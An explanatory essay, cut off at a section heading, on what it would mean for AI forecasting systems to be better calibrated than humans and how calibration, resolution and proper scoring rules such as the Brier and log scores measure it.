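# Superhuman calibration in AI forecasters: what it would mean and how it could be measured

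## What calibration is, and what it would mean to exceed humans at it

An AI forecaster is a system that gives probabilities for future events. It usually consists of one or more language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that use search tools and follow a fixed research procedure. Since 2024, several research groups have claimed that such systems forecast about as well as people do, and at least one group has called its system superhuman. That word can mean different things, and evidence that a system is superhuman in one sense may not show that it is superhuman in another.

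A forecasting question concerns an event that will clearly have happened, or not, by some date. On Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts, one question was whether Brent crude oil would top $140 a barrel before May 2022 (Metaculus, *FAQ*). Settlement is when someone with authority over the question declares the outcome. Metaculus' *Question writing*, the site's rules for authors, allows only its administrators to do this. A probability forecast gives the chance of the event as a number between 0 and 100%, instead of a plain yes or no.

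Prediction markets and crowd forecasts are two common ways to pool the views of many people. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents on a one-dollar contract is roughly a forecast of 40%. In a crowd forecast, each person states a probability without trading, and the organisers combine the numbers, for instance by taking the median.

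Some individuals are much better at this than others. A superforecaster is someone chosen for a record of unusually accurate tournament forecasts. Good Judgment Inc. owns the trademark on the word, and its representative Hatch says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the company considers only people who have forecast at least 100 questions on its public site. Metaculus hires its own top performers and calls them Pros. According to Metaculus, every Pro has forecast at least 176 questions that have since been settled, and the median Pro has forecast over 900 such questions. Hatch insists that Pros are not Superforecasters, so writers who refer to "the best humans" need to specify which group they mean.

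The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a 2026 test of an AI forecaster built by the company FutureSearch. The blogger asked it for the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%. The three forecasts are close, but they could share the same mistake, and the question will not resolve until 2040.

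### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same goes for every other probability the forecaster uses. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes a plot of observed frequency against stated probability, which for a well-calibrated forecaster is the diagonal. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes calibration as a joint property of the predictions and the events. Assessing it takes many forecasts and their outcomes, because a single forecast can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. Rain after a single forecast of 30% doesn't count against the forecaster.

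Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100 in some town, and a forecaster who consults only the almanac says 30% every morning. After 100 days his forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because he gave a 30% chance of rain each day and it rained on 30% of them, but they don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call such a forecaster well calibrated "but clearly useless".

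His colleague studies satellite pictures. She says 10% on 60 of the days and 60% on the other 40. Six of the 60 days and 24 of the 40 turn out wet, so she is exactly as well calibrated as he is. Her forecasts also have resolution, which his lack, because she sorts the days into groups that turn out wet at different rates. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, defines resolution in much the same way. By its definition, a constant forecast of the long-run frequency has no resolution.

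Resolution does not require calibration. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain before every dry day and 10% before every wet one has terrible calibration but excellent resolution, and anyone who notices the pattern can predict rain perfectly by reversing the forecasts. A consistent calibration error is easy to fix, but a lack of resolution is not, and this asymmetry matters a good deal for AI systems. If rain falls on only 20% of the days when a forecaster says 30%, the usual remedy, which Dawid mentions, is to treat his 30% as 20%. No such formula can give the almanac forecaster his colleague's resolution, because his forecasts contain no information about which days will be wet.

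DeGroot and Fienberg formalize this comparison as a relation they call refinement. Of two well-calibrated forecasters, A is at least as refined as B if someone with only A's forecasts could add randomness to them and produce forecasts with the same statistical properties as B's. Someone with the satellite forecaster's numbers can reproduce the almanac's by ignoring the satellite data and always writing 30%, but no one can reproduce the satellite forecaster's numbers from the almanac's alone. The constant forecast is the least refined, and the most refined forecaster says only 0 or 100% and is always right.

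Between the extremes, refinement cannot rank every pair of forecasters. A storm specialist might be certain, and correct, about ten wet days and say 22% on the other 90, of which 20 are wet. He is also calibrated. He knows some storms for sure, which the satellite forecaster never does, but she is better at picking out dry days, so neither is more refined than the other. Choosing an overall winner requires a score, and different scores can weigh storms and dry days differently.

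A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows how easily a calibration check can miss all this. They generated 10,000 outcomes and gave them to four artificial forecasters. The first had all the available information and used it perfectly. The second knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes. The third mixed a built-in error into its forecasts. The fourth assigned each forecast at random to one of three students, of whom one aimed too high, one aimed too low, and one was too vague. A standard check, which looks at where in each forecast's range the outcome fell, gave essentially the same result for all four. The researchers recommend maximizing sharpness, meaning how specific the forecasts are, subject to calibration.

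A forecaster's confidence in its own calibration is not evidence that it is well calibrated. Dawid proved that anyone whose forecasts obey the laws of probability, and who keeps forecasting as outcomes come in, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad their record so far. He saw this as a problem for the theory of rational belief.

### Five things "superhuman" could mean

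In the narrowest sense, exceeding humans at calibration means having a smaller calibration error than the best humans on the same questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Hatch wants all forecasters in any contest to have the same questions, start time, access to information and scoring rules. This seems right, since a forecaster who starts a week later has an extra week of news.

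Better calibration does not by itself make a forecaster more useful. Suppose the answer to 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions turns out to be yes. A bot that knows this base rate and answers 30% to every question has a calibration error of zero. A human team says 85% on 30 questions, of which 24 resolve yes, and 10% on the other 70, of which six resolve yes. Its forecasts are five points too high on the first group and between one and two points too high on the second. The bot is better calibrated, but the team is more useful because it separates likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration error also cannot fall below zero, so if the best humans are already close to zero, a machine has little room to improve on them.

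When people imagine a machine that sees further than humans, they usually have in mind foresight, which means equal calibration with higher resolution. On the same 100 questions, a system with more foresight than the team might say 90% on 30 of them, of which 27 happen, and 4% on the other 70, of which three happen. The limit on foresight is much less clear, because part of every outcome is irreducible uncertainty, which no forecaster could remove with the information available at the time, and nobody knows how large that part is. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* puts about 70% on AI systems going far beyond the human level instead of stalling near it, though this is one blogger's self-described guess.

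An AI forecaster could also exceed humans in robustness, meaning that it stays calibrated where people's calibration breaks down. This can happen with very small probabilities. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 200 events, about two should happen. If the right probability was 0.1%, most likely none will. A record of 200 forecasts is barely enough to distinguish the two, though the difference would matter greatly to someone insuring against a disaster. Calibration can also break down over long horizons, because few people have a scored record on questions that take decades to settle.

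Narrow sub-groups of questions are the least obvious case, because a forecaster can be well calibrated overall but not within them. In Dawid's example, a forecaster assumes that each day's weather is independent of the last and forecasts rain each day at its frequency so far. Over all days he will be well calibrated. But if rain comes in spells, days that follow a wet day are wetter than average, and his forecasts for them are too low. Gneiting and colleagues call calibration "complete" if it holds in every subsequence of the forecasts as well as overall.

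Real crowds have weak spots of this kind. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* reports Brier scores for the Metaculus crowd (the Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, so lower is better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25). The crowd scored 0.127 across all the questions in the analysis, but 0.210 on questions about AI. Predictions from simple category frequencies scored about the same on both sets, 0.247 and 0.248, so the AI questions were not harder for that crude method, but the crowd improved on it much less there. These scores measure accuracy as a whole, not calibration alone, but they show that an overall score may not reveal a weak area. One superforecaster, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, expects the last stretch to be "brutally hard" for AI, and gives robustness across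 odd types of question as one reason.

An AI forecaster could also exceed humans in scale, by producing forecasts of human-level quality at a volume and speed that no human can match. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) advertised forecasts within seconds, at a cost several orders of magnitude lower than a prediction market's. The Astral Codex Ten blogger reckons that putting his question about colds to a team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

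Scale is easy to mistake for foresight, above all where money is involved. The founder of one AI forecasting company told the same blogger that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Suppose that is true. It sounds like a machine that knows the future better than the traders do. But a good human trader needs hours to find a mispriced contract and hours more to work out a probability, and can then stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A bot can repeat this on hundreds of markets a week. So judgment no better than a skilled person's might produce the fortune, and trading profits do not show by themselves which of the two is at work. (People whose bots lost the $35 are also less likely to bring it up at conferences.)

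The final standard is to beat the best aggregate forecast, not only an individual. Individual errors partly cancel in a crowd, so a crowd forecast tends to beat most of the people in it. But there are many kinds of aggregate, and they differ in accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) used data from a large multi-year competition to compare a prediction market with polls of forecasting teams. The market and the polls were statistically tied, but small elite crowds outperformed larger ones. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which covers the research project that identified the first superforecasters, reports that teams of ordinary forecasters did about 10% better than the plain crowd. It also quotes an estimate that superforecasters beat the project's own prediction market by 25 or 30%. A system could therefore beat a large public crowd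 and still lose to a dozen well-chosen people who pool their forecasts.

### The critics' definition

Phan and colleagues reported that their bot, FiveThirtyNine, was about as accurate as the Metaculus crowd. They argued that crowds are mostly superhuman, so the bot was too, though they also called it "decidedly subhuman in delimited ways". Their claim amounted to equality with one aggregate, plus the ability to forecast at scale.

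Within days, FutureSearch published *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, a rebuttal of this paper and three others. The company declared a conflict of interest, since cheap superhuman bots would make much of its own work obsolete. It proposed calling an AI forecaster "superhuman" if it consistently outperforms the crowd forecast on a sufficiently large number of randomly selected questions from a high-quality platform, and "human-level" if it only matches the crowd.

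Each condition blocks a particular shortcut. One of the four papers used only 31 questions, far too few to distinguish skill from luck. Random selection stops anyone from filling the test with easy cases. The meteorologists' site gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but of little value. The condition about the platform is there because another paper took its human baseline from the site Manifold, where many of the markets it used probably had few traders. FutureSearch also suggested a fairness test: if a system beats the crowd only after its makers have adjusted its probabilities with a correcting formula, they should apply the same formula to the crowd's probabilities and compare again.

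Of the five senses, this definition covers beating an aggregate, but only in a mild form, because the crowd on a public platform is not the best aggregate. (A footnote drops a stricter requirement, beating any human or combination of humans, as too hard to measure.) The definition does not separate tighter calibration from foresight, since either can improve an accuracy score. It leaves out scale entirely and robustness mostly, since a random draw from a platform will consist largely of ordinary questions that resolve soon.

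One commenter objected that the definition set the bar unfairly high, because the crowd routinely performs at a superhuman level. FutureSearch replied that a few keen and clever humans do about as well as the crowd. Another commenter pointed out that the Metaculus crowd forecast is strong partly because it gives recent predictions more weight, so a bot might win because it has newer information rather than better judgment. I think the second objection is more serious if the claim is about judgment, and Hatch's rule about equal information would address it. The bar is sensible for the claim "more accurate than what the public already gets for free", but too low for "better than the best humans".

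A bot can be superhuman in one sense but not in another, as two hypothetical bots show. The first consistently beats the Metaculus crowd, but all of its advantage comes from elections and economic statistics, where data are plentiful. When it gives a coup a 2% chance, coups happen 6% of the time. It passes FutureSearch's test but fails on robustness, and a foreign ministry that relied on it would underestimate the risk of coups. The second bot only ties with the crowd, so it fails the test, but it might well be more useful than the first because it answers ten thousand questions an hour, including all those that no crowd will ever forecast.

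To show that machines are more tightly calibrated than people, researchers need a large set of settled questions that both answered at the same time. To measure foresight, they need accuracy scores that can be split into calibration and resolution. To test robustness, they must sort the record by type of question, and where outcomes are decades away, they can only check indirectly, such as by testing whether a system's answers to related questions are consistent. Testing scale means measuring cost and speed as well as accuracy. To find out whether a system beats the best aggregate forecast, researchers must run live contests with elite teams or compare its forecasts with market prices from the same moment. Tests on past questions are faster and can provide evidence on most of these measures, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*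 that information about the outcome can leak into such tests in many ways, and that a good result may not carry over to forecasting the real future.

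## How probability forecasts are scored

Nearly every comparison between an AI forecaster and a human one uses the Brier score, the log score or something built from them. Both are scoring rules, meaning formulas that turn a stated probability and an outcome into a number. A forecaster's overall score is the average of those numbers over many questions. The two rules differ mainly in how they score very small probabilities, which matters for forecasts of disasters.

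### The Brier score

Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, wanted to stop forecasters from gaming their evaluations. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out what the weather would do. His remedy was to score forecasts by the mean squared difference between probability and outcome. For N yes-or-no questions, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't,

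Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Perfect forecasts score 0 and the worst possible ones score 1. (Brier's own version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the modern figure for a yes-or-no question. The ten rain forecasts in his paper score 0.19, which would be 0.095 today.)

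The squaring is what prevents gaming. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but says p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her forecast doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only if p = q. So she gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

If the errors were not squared, forecasters could score better by misreporting their beliefs. Someone who believes an event has a 40% chance of happening and says so would have an expected error of 0.48, but she could cut it to 0.40, the lowest possible, by saying 0%.

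The proof assumes that forecasters want the best expected score. DeGroot and Fienberg saw little reason to believe this. In a contest with one big prize for first place, for instance, a middling forecaster might do better to make every forecast more extreme than their actual belief and hope to get lucky.

### The log score

The log score, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who gave 100% to the correct outcome gets 0, and one who gave it 0% gets minus infinity. The log score is also proper. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which peaks where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), and that happens only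 at p = q.

A single Brier penalty can never exceed 1, while a log penalty has no limit. A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen receives a Brier penalty of 0.98 and a log penalty of 4.6 nats. At 99.99%, the penalties are about 1.00 and 9.2 nats. *Automated Oracle*, accelxr's newsletter survey of AI forecasting, warns that one such mistake can dominate the average log score on a small set of questions, so a risk-averse forecaster might move every forecast towards 50%.

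### Splitting the score into parts

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into three parts, which lets researchers measure calibration and resolution separately. First, group the questions by the probability stated. Suppose a forecaster said pₖ on nₖ of the N questions, and a fraction fₖ of those events happened, while a fraction f of all the events happened. Then

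Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)²

uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between each forecast probability and how often events given that probability happened. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them.

Suppose three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, and 40 of the events happen. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

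Forecaster A says 40% every time. A has no calibration error and no resolution, and scores 0.24.

Forecaster B assigns 20% to 50 questions, of which 10 happen, and 60% to the other 50, of which 30 happen. B is also perfectly calibrated. Each group's frequency differs from the overall 40% by 20 percentage points, so B's resolution is 0.2² = 0.04 and B scores 0.20.

Forecaster C says 10% on 50 questions, and two of those events happen. C says 90% on the other 50, and 38 happen. The observed frequencies are 4% and 76%, so C's forecasts are too high by six percentage points in the first group and 14 in the second. C is overconfident that the likely events will happen and underconfident that the unlikely ones won't. The calibration error is the average of 0.06² and 0.14², or 0.0116. But C's resolution is 0.36² = 0.1296, so the score is 0.24 − 0.1296 + 0.0116 = 0.122.

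| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.673 |
| B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.587 |
| C | 0.0116 | 0.1296 | 0.122 | −0.413 |
| C, recalibrated | 0 | 0.1296 | 0.1104 | −0.360 |

C is the only one of the three with any calibration error, and C is easily the best on both scores.

### Repairing calibration afterwards

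The last row of the table replaces each of C's forecasts with the frequency for its group, so 10% becomes 4% and 90% becomes 76%. Siegert showed in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* that Murphy's terms are differences between scores of this kind. Calibration error is the amount by which the correction lowers C's score, 0.122 − 0.1104 = 0.0116. Resolution is the difference between the score for always forecasting the base rate and the score for the corrected forecasts, 0.24 − 0.1104 = 0.1296. The correction does not change resolution, and no correction of this kind can raise it, as Zhu and Ebert also note in their guidance on verifying weather forecasts.

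This correction uses hindsight, since nobody knew the 4% and the 76% until the questions settled. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, proved that a correction made at the time of each forecast lowers the Brier score by as much in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. It replaces the forecaster's number with the frequency of events on the earlier occasions when the forecaster stated that same number. If C says 90% for the 31st time, and 23 of the previous 30 events happened, the corrected forecast is 77%.

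Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration in the long run without knowing anything about the weather. "Calibeating: Beating Forecasters at Their Own Game" cites this result and concludes that a test of expertise should use the Brier score and not calibration alone.

Real forecasters use many different numbers, most of them rarely, so developers of AI systems usually fit a smooth correcting curve instead, most often with a method called Platt scaling. The gain from recalibration is also smaller than the table suggests. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that splitting the score of a finite record overestimates what recalibration could achieve. C's correction and score came from the same 100 outcomes. In the extreme case, a forecaster never states the same number twice. Each group then contains one question, so its frequency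 is 0 or 100% and the "recalibrated" forecasts are perfect.

To avoid this, analysts group nearby forecasts into bins, such as all those from 60% to 70%. The choice of bins can change the calibration error, so calibration errors from two papers that used different bins may not be comparable. Siegert also notes that with binned forecasts, the three terms may no longer add up to the original score.

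Until someone corrects C's forecasts, trading on them can also lose money. Suppose a contract costs $85 and pays $100 if the event happens. If C's forecast of 90% were right, the contract would be a bargain. Buying all 50 such contracts costs $4,250 and pays out $3,800, for a loss of $450. A trader who followed B, who never says more than 60%, would have bought nothing, so B is the better adviser at this price despite a much worse Brier score. If the contracts cost $70, the same 50 purchases make a profit of $300, which a trader following B would miss.

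### Small errors and rare events

By the formula in the proof, forecasting p when the right probability is q raises the expected Brier score by (p − q)². If B's forecasts were all two percentage points too high, B's score would rise by only 0.02² = 0.0004, from 0.2000 to 0.2004, which is a hundredth of B's lead over A. So two forecasters can differ in calibration and still be practically tied on a leaderboard. If an AI system were better calibrated than the best humans by a point or two, its Brier score would be only slightly better as a result, so anyone who claims such an advantage has to report calibration error separately.

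The Brier score is even less sensitive near zero. Suppose the right probability of some disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. She is wrong by a factor of ten, but the expected cost is 0.009² = 0.000081, about a fifth of the cost of a two-point error. In log score the same mistake costs

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats

Forecasting 52% when the true probability is 50% raises the expected log loss by only about 0.0008 nats. The error about the disaster is therefore about 18 times worse than this one under the log score, but about five times less serious under the Brier score.

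Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each covering a different disaster with a 1% chance of happening this year, and about ten of the disasters happen. A forecaster who gave each one a 1% chance has a Brier score of 0.0099, and one who gave each a 0.1% chance has 0.00998, so both look very good. Their log scores are −0.056 and −0.070, a difference of about 25%. An insurer that set premiums using the second forecaster's probabilities would collect about a tenth of what it paid out.

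For rare events, the Brier score penalizes underestimating the probability lightly compared with overestimating it. If the true probability is 1%, forecasting 5% adds 0.0016 to the expected penalty, about 20 times as much as forecasting 0.1% adds. Under the log score, the 5% forecast adds less than twice as much as the 0.1% forecast. Metaculus says it chose the log score partly because one of its main goals is to forecast consequential tail events, and it believes log scores are better for that.

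It can take many questions for the log score to reveal complacency, though. Nothing happens on about 99 of every 100 such questions, and each time the forecaster who said 0.1% scores slightly better than the one who said 1%, whichever rule is used. With 100 independent questions of this kind, there is more than a one-in-three chance that no disaster happens, in which case the complacent forecaster has the better total score.

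The log score can also penalize errors too heavily for everyday purposes. If C rounded every forecast to 0 or 100%, C would be wrong 14 times out of 100. C's Brier score would be 0.14, still clearly better than B's, but the log score would be minus infinity. The Brier ranking seems sensible for deciding when to carry an umbrella. But a forecaster who calls events impossible that then happen should probably rank below almost anyone when the question is whether a reactor is safe.

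### When all proper scores agree

Sometimes the choice of scoring rule doesn't matter. DeGroot and Fienberg's concept of refinement identifies those cases. One calibrated forecaster is more refined than another if adding randomness can turn the first's forecasts into the second's, but not the reverse. The recalibrated C, for example, says 4% or 76%. If we randomly replace each 4% with 20% seven times out of nine and 60% the other two, and each 76% with 60% seven times out of nine and 20% the other two, then 20% of the events that now carry a 20% forecast should happen, and likewise for 60%. These forecasts are as good as B's, and making them requires no knowledge of B. B's forecasts can't be turned into C's this way, so the recalibrated C is more refined than B.

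DeGroot and Fienberg proved that whenever this holds, the more refined forecaster gets a better expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule (one where only the honest answer gets the best expected score). A researcher who finds this pattern doesn't have to defend the choice among these rules.

If neither forecaster is more refined, as with the satellite forecaster and the storm specialist, the choice of scoring rule does matter. The satellite forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.150 against the specialist's 0.156. But a harbour master who closes the port only when rain is at least 90% likely would get ten correct warnings from the specialist and none from the satellite forecaster.

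Gneiting and colleagues recommend a different approach, "sharpness subject to calibration". For yes-or-no questions, sharpness means how close the probabilities are to 0 or 100%. It depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can measure it before any questions have settled. Sharpness alone doesn't make forecasts good, since the version of C who rounds every probability to 0 or 100% is as sharp as possible but scores worse than the original. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, though, the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so more sharpness means more resolution. Gneiting and colleagues conjecture that, with a strong enough notion of calibration, the sharpest calibrated forecasts would be the ideal ones.

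Under a strict reading of their principle, B ranks above the uncorrected C because C isn't calibrated, but C has the better Brier score. After recalibration, C ranks above B on both measures. The corrected ranking is more relevant to how much information about the future a system's forecasts contain, and the uncorrected one matters more to people who will use the forecasts without adjusting them. FutureSearch demands that any correcting formula also be applied to the human crowd, which is a way to keep the corrected comparison fair.

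### Skill scores and different sets of questions

A Brier score of 0.122 means little without something to compare it with. A skill score compares it with a simple reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / reference's score)

If the reference is the constant base rate, which scores 0.24, then A has no skill, B has 17% and C has 49%.

Choosing a weak reference can easily inflate these figures. Even A has 4% skill against someone who always says 50%, and so scores 0.25. The base rate can be a weak reference too, especially where there is a trend. Siegert scored 27 years of forecasts of average European summer temperature, using a score related to the Brier score but designed for quantities. The forecasts had a skill of more than a third against the long-run distribution of temperatures, but less than a quarter against a simple formula that picks up some of the warming trend by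 using the previous summer's temperature.

The base rate in the formula is also known only in hindsight. Brier's forecaster would have had to estimate it from past records. If those records had given a rate of 20% for a period when it rained 30% of the time, his constant forecast would have scored 0.44 instead of 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale.

The uncertainty term is one reason raw scores on different sets of questions are not comparable. If only 10 of 100 events happen, uncertainty is 0.09, and someone who says 10% every time scores 0.09. That is better than C's 0.122, but it takes no ability to tell one question from another. Real question sets differ enough for this to matter. Metaculus reports that 80% of the yes-or-no questions in its tournament for bots in the second quarter of 2025 settled as "No", compared with 70% on its main feed. A forecaster who knew only those percentages would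 score 0.16 on the first set and 0.21 on the second, a bigger gap than between A and B.

Matching the base rates doesn't solve the problem, because some questions are more predictable than others. Nobody can expect to beat 0.25 on the toss of a fair coin. If it rains exactly every second day, the base rate is also 50%, but anyone who notices the pattern can score 0.

The same forecaster can therefore have several quite different scores. According to accelxr, an AI system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on one benchmark and 0.126 on another. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* put the Metaculus crowd's overall Brier score at 0.126, but a reader later found that the site showed 0.092 for what seemed to be the same period. Moving the cut-off date brought the figure back to 0.124. If an AI is reported to have scored 0.11 and the crowd 0.13, the first thing to check is whether they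 answered the same questions. The ForecastBench leaderboard tries to make scores comparable by adjusting for the difficulty of each question and reporting a rescaled "Brier Index".

### Peer and head-to-head scores

Metaculus adjusts for a question's difficulty by comparing people who answered the same question. Its Peer score is the forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else, multiplied by 100. Suppose A, B and C are the only people to forecast a question, they give 40%, 60% and 90%, and the event happens. C's Peer score is the average of 100 × ln(0.9/0.6) and 100 × ln(0.9/0.4), which is about +61. B gets 0 and A gets about −61. The scores always add up to zero, and if the question was easy for everyone, nobody gains much from getting it right.

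A head-to-head score compares two forecasters in the same way. On this question, C's score against B is 100 × ln(0.9/0.6) = +41. If the event had not happened, the score would have been 100 × ln(0.1/0.4) = −139, because C gave that outcome only a 10% chance and B gave it 40%. C averages +17 against B over all 100 questions, and the recalibrated C would average +23.

An average score of −20 means that a forecaster typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the opponent did, for instance 61% where the opponent said 75%. In its tournaments, Metaculus calculates these scores from each side's forecast when a question closes. The ordinary Peer score covers the whole time a question is open, which favours people who forecast early and keep updating.

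These scores remove much of the effect of question difficulty, but they depend on how skilled the other forecasters are. The Metaculus crowd forecast has an average Peer score of 12.9 against the site's users. Metaculus cautions that a good score in its AI tournament is not equivalent, because the competitors differ in skill. A bot could earn a high Peer score against weak bots and still forecast worse than the Pros.

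These scores also depend on how much room the questions leave for disagreement. If the organisers added another 100 questions on which B and C gave identical forecasts, C's average lead would halve, from 17 to about 9, though neither forecaster had become better or worse. A score near zero may therefore mean that a bot is as good as the Pros, or only that the better forecaster had no chance to show its skill on most of the questions.

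## What a record of calibration can and cannot prove

To look for a calibration advantage of only a percentage point or two, analysts usually start with a calibration curve, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. They sort the settled forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and plot one point for each bin. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. Forecaster C from the previous section would have two points below the diagonal, because C's 10% forecasts came true 4% of the time and C's 90% forecasts came true 76% of the time.

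Large calibration errors are easy to detect. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a survey of the theory, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts that pundits made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave their rosy scenarios a 65% chance, but only 15% happened. Pessimists gave their bleak scenarios a 70% chance, but only 12% happened. If the questions are independent, ten forecasts are usually enough to expose an error that large, but a claim of superhuman calibration depends on much smaller errors.

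### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the curve to one number. It is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the share of forecasts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |pₖ − fₖ|

Here pₖ is the average forecast in a bin and fₖ is the observed frequency. C's gaps of six and 14 points average out to an ECE of 10 points. (The calibration term in the Brier score squares these distances instead.)

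Averaging within a bin can hide errors. Suppose a forecaster gives 82% to 50 events, of which 46 happen, and 98% to another 50, of which 44 happen. Every forecast is ten points off. But if the analyst puts them all in one bin from 80 to 100%, the average forecast and the frequency are both 90%, so the ECE is zero. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proved that with unlimited data a binned estimate can never exceed the true calibration error and will often fall short of it. The paper also tested this on an image-recognition model recalibrated with Platt scaling, using 25,000 fresh images. With 15 bins, the number an earlier paper had used, the measured error was about 0.02. With finer bins, it was at least twice as large. Published calibration errors for AI forecasters that developers recalibrated with Platt scaling may also be too low.

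A short record creates a bias in the opposite direction. Ten tosses of a fair coin often don't give five heads, so even perfect forecasts will show gaps. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster spreads 100 forecasts evenly over ten bins, the expected ECE is about 10 points, as bad as C's. With 1,000 forecasts it is about 3 points, and with 10,000 about 1. A bot with 10,000 settled forecasts could therefore look better calibrated than a human with 300 even if both were perfect, because the bot's expected ECE would be about 1 point and the human's about 6. An estimator that Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology corrects for this bias by subtracting the part of each gap that chance alone would produce.

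Tiny changes in the forecasts or the number of bins can also cause large changes in ECE. Suppose a forecaster gives 49% to 50 events that don't happen and 51% to 50 that do. With ten equal bins, the boundary at 50% separates the two groups, and the ECE is 49 points. With eleven, both groups fall in the middle bin, and the ECE is zero. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) give a similar example in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, and cite two experiments in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models appeared better calibrated.

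They propose instead measuring how far the forecasts would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. In the example, this distance is one point, since the forecaster could say 50% every time. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the distance exactly is infeasible in general, but gives a workable method for a finished list of forecasts and outcomes. Błasiok and colleagues recommend approximations that avoid fixed bins. For people who still want to use bins, they recommend shifting all the boundaries by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the result, which gives an upper bound on the distance. But with ten bins, this adds ten points, so the bound is too loose to settle a dispute over one or two points.

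### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose a forecaster has said 90% many times, and an analyst wants to know whether the events really happen 90% of the time or only 88%. By convention, the analyst accepts a 5% chance of failing a calibrated forecaster and wants an 80% chance of catching a miscalibrated one. If the stated probability is p, the true frequency is q and the questions are independent, the number of settled forecasts required is roughly

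n = [1.96√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

An analyst needs about 1,850 forecasts made at 90% to distinguish a true frequency of 90% from one of 88%. With that many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's observed frequency will land between 88.6% and 91.4% about 95% of the time, so the analyst fails anyone outside that range. If the true frequency is 88%, the observed frequency will fall below 88.6% about four times in five.

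| Stated probability | True frequency | Settled forecasts required |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | about 85 |
| 70% | 60% | about 170 |
| 90% | 88% | about 1,850 |
| 50% | 48% | about 4,900 |
| 1% | 2% | about 980 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 9,900 |

Halving the error roughly quadruples the number, so telling 89% from 90% takes about 7,200 forecasts. For rare events, what matters is how many of them happen. In each of the last two rows, a calibrated forecaster would expect about ten events and the miscalibrated one about 20. It just takes ten times as many questions to see them at 0.1% as at 1%. (The formula assumes a bell curve, which makes it slightly optimistic for rare events.)

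Human forecasting records can be too short to reveal small calibration errors. The median Metaculus Pro has about 900 settled forecasts, or about 90 per bin if they are spread evenly over ten bins. That is enough to detect a ten-point error in forecasts near 90%, but detecting a five-point error would take over 300 forecasts in that bin. Testing every bin also raises the risk of a false alarm. With a separate 5% test on each of ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 40% chance of failing at least one.

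### Questions that settle together

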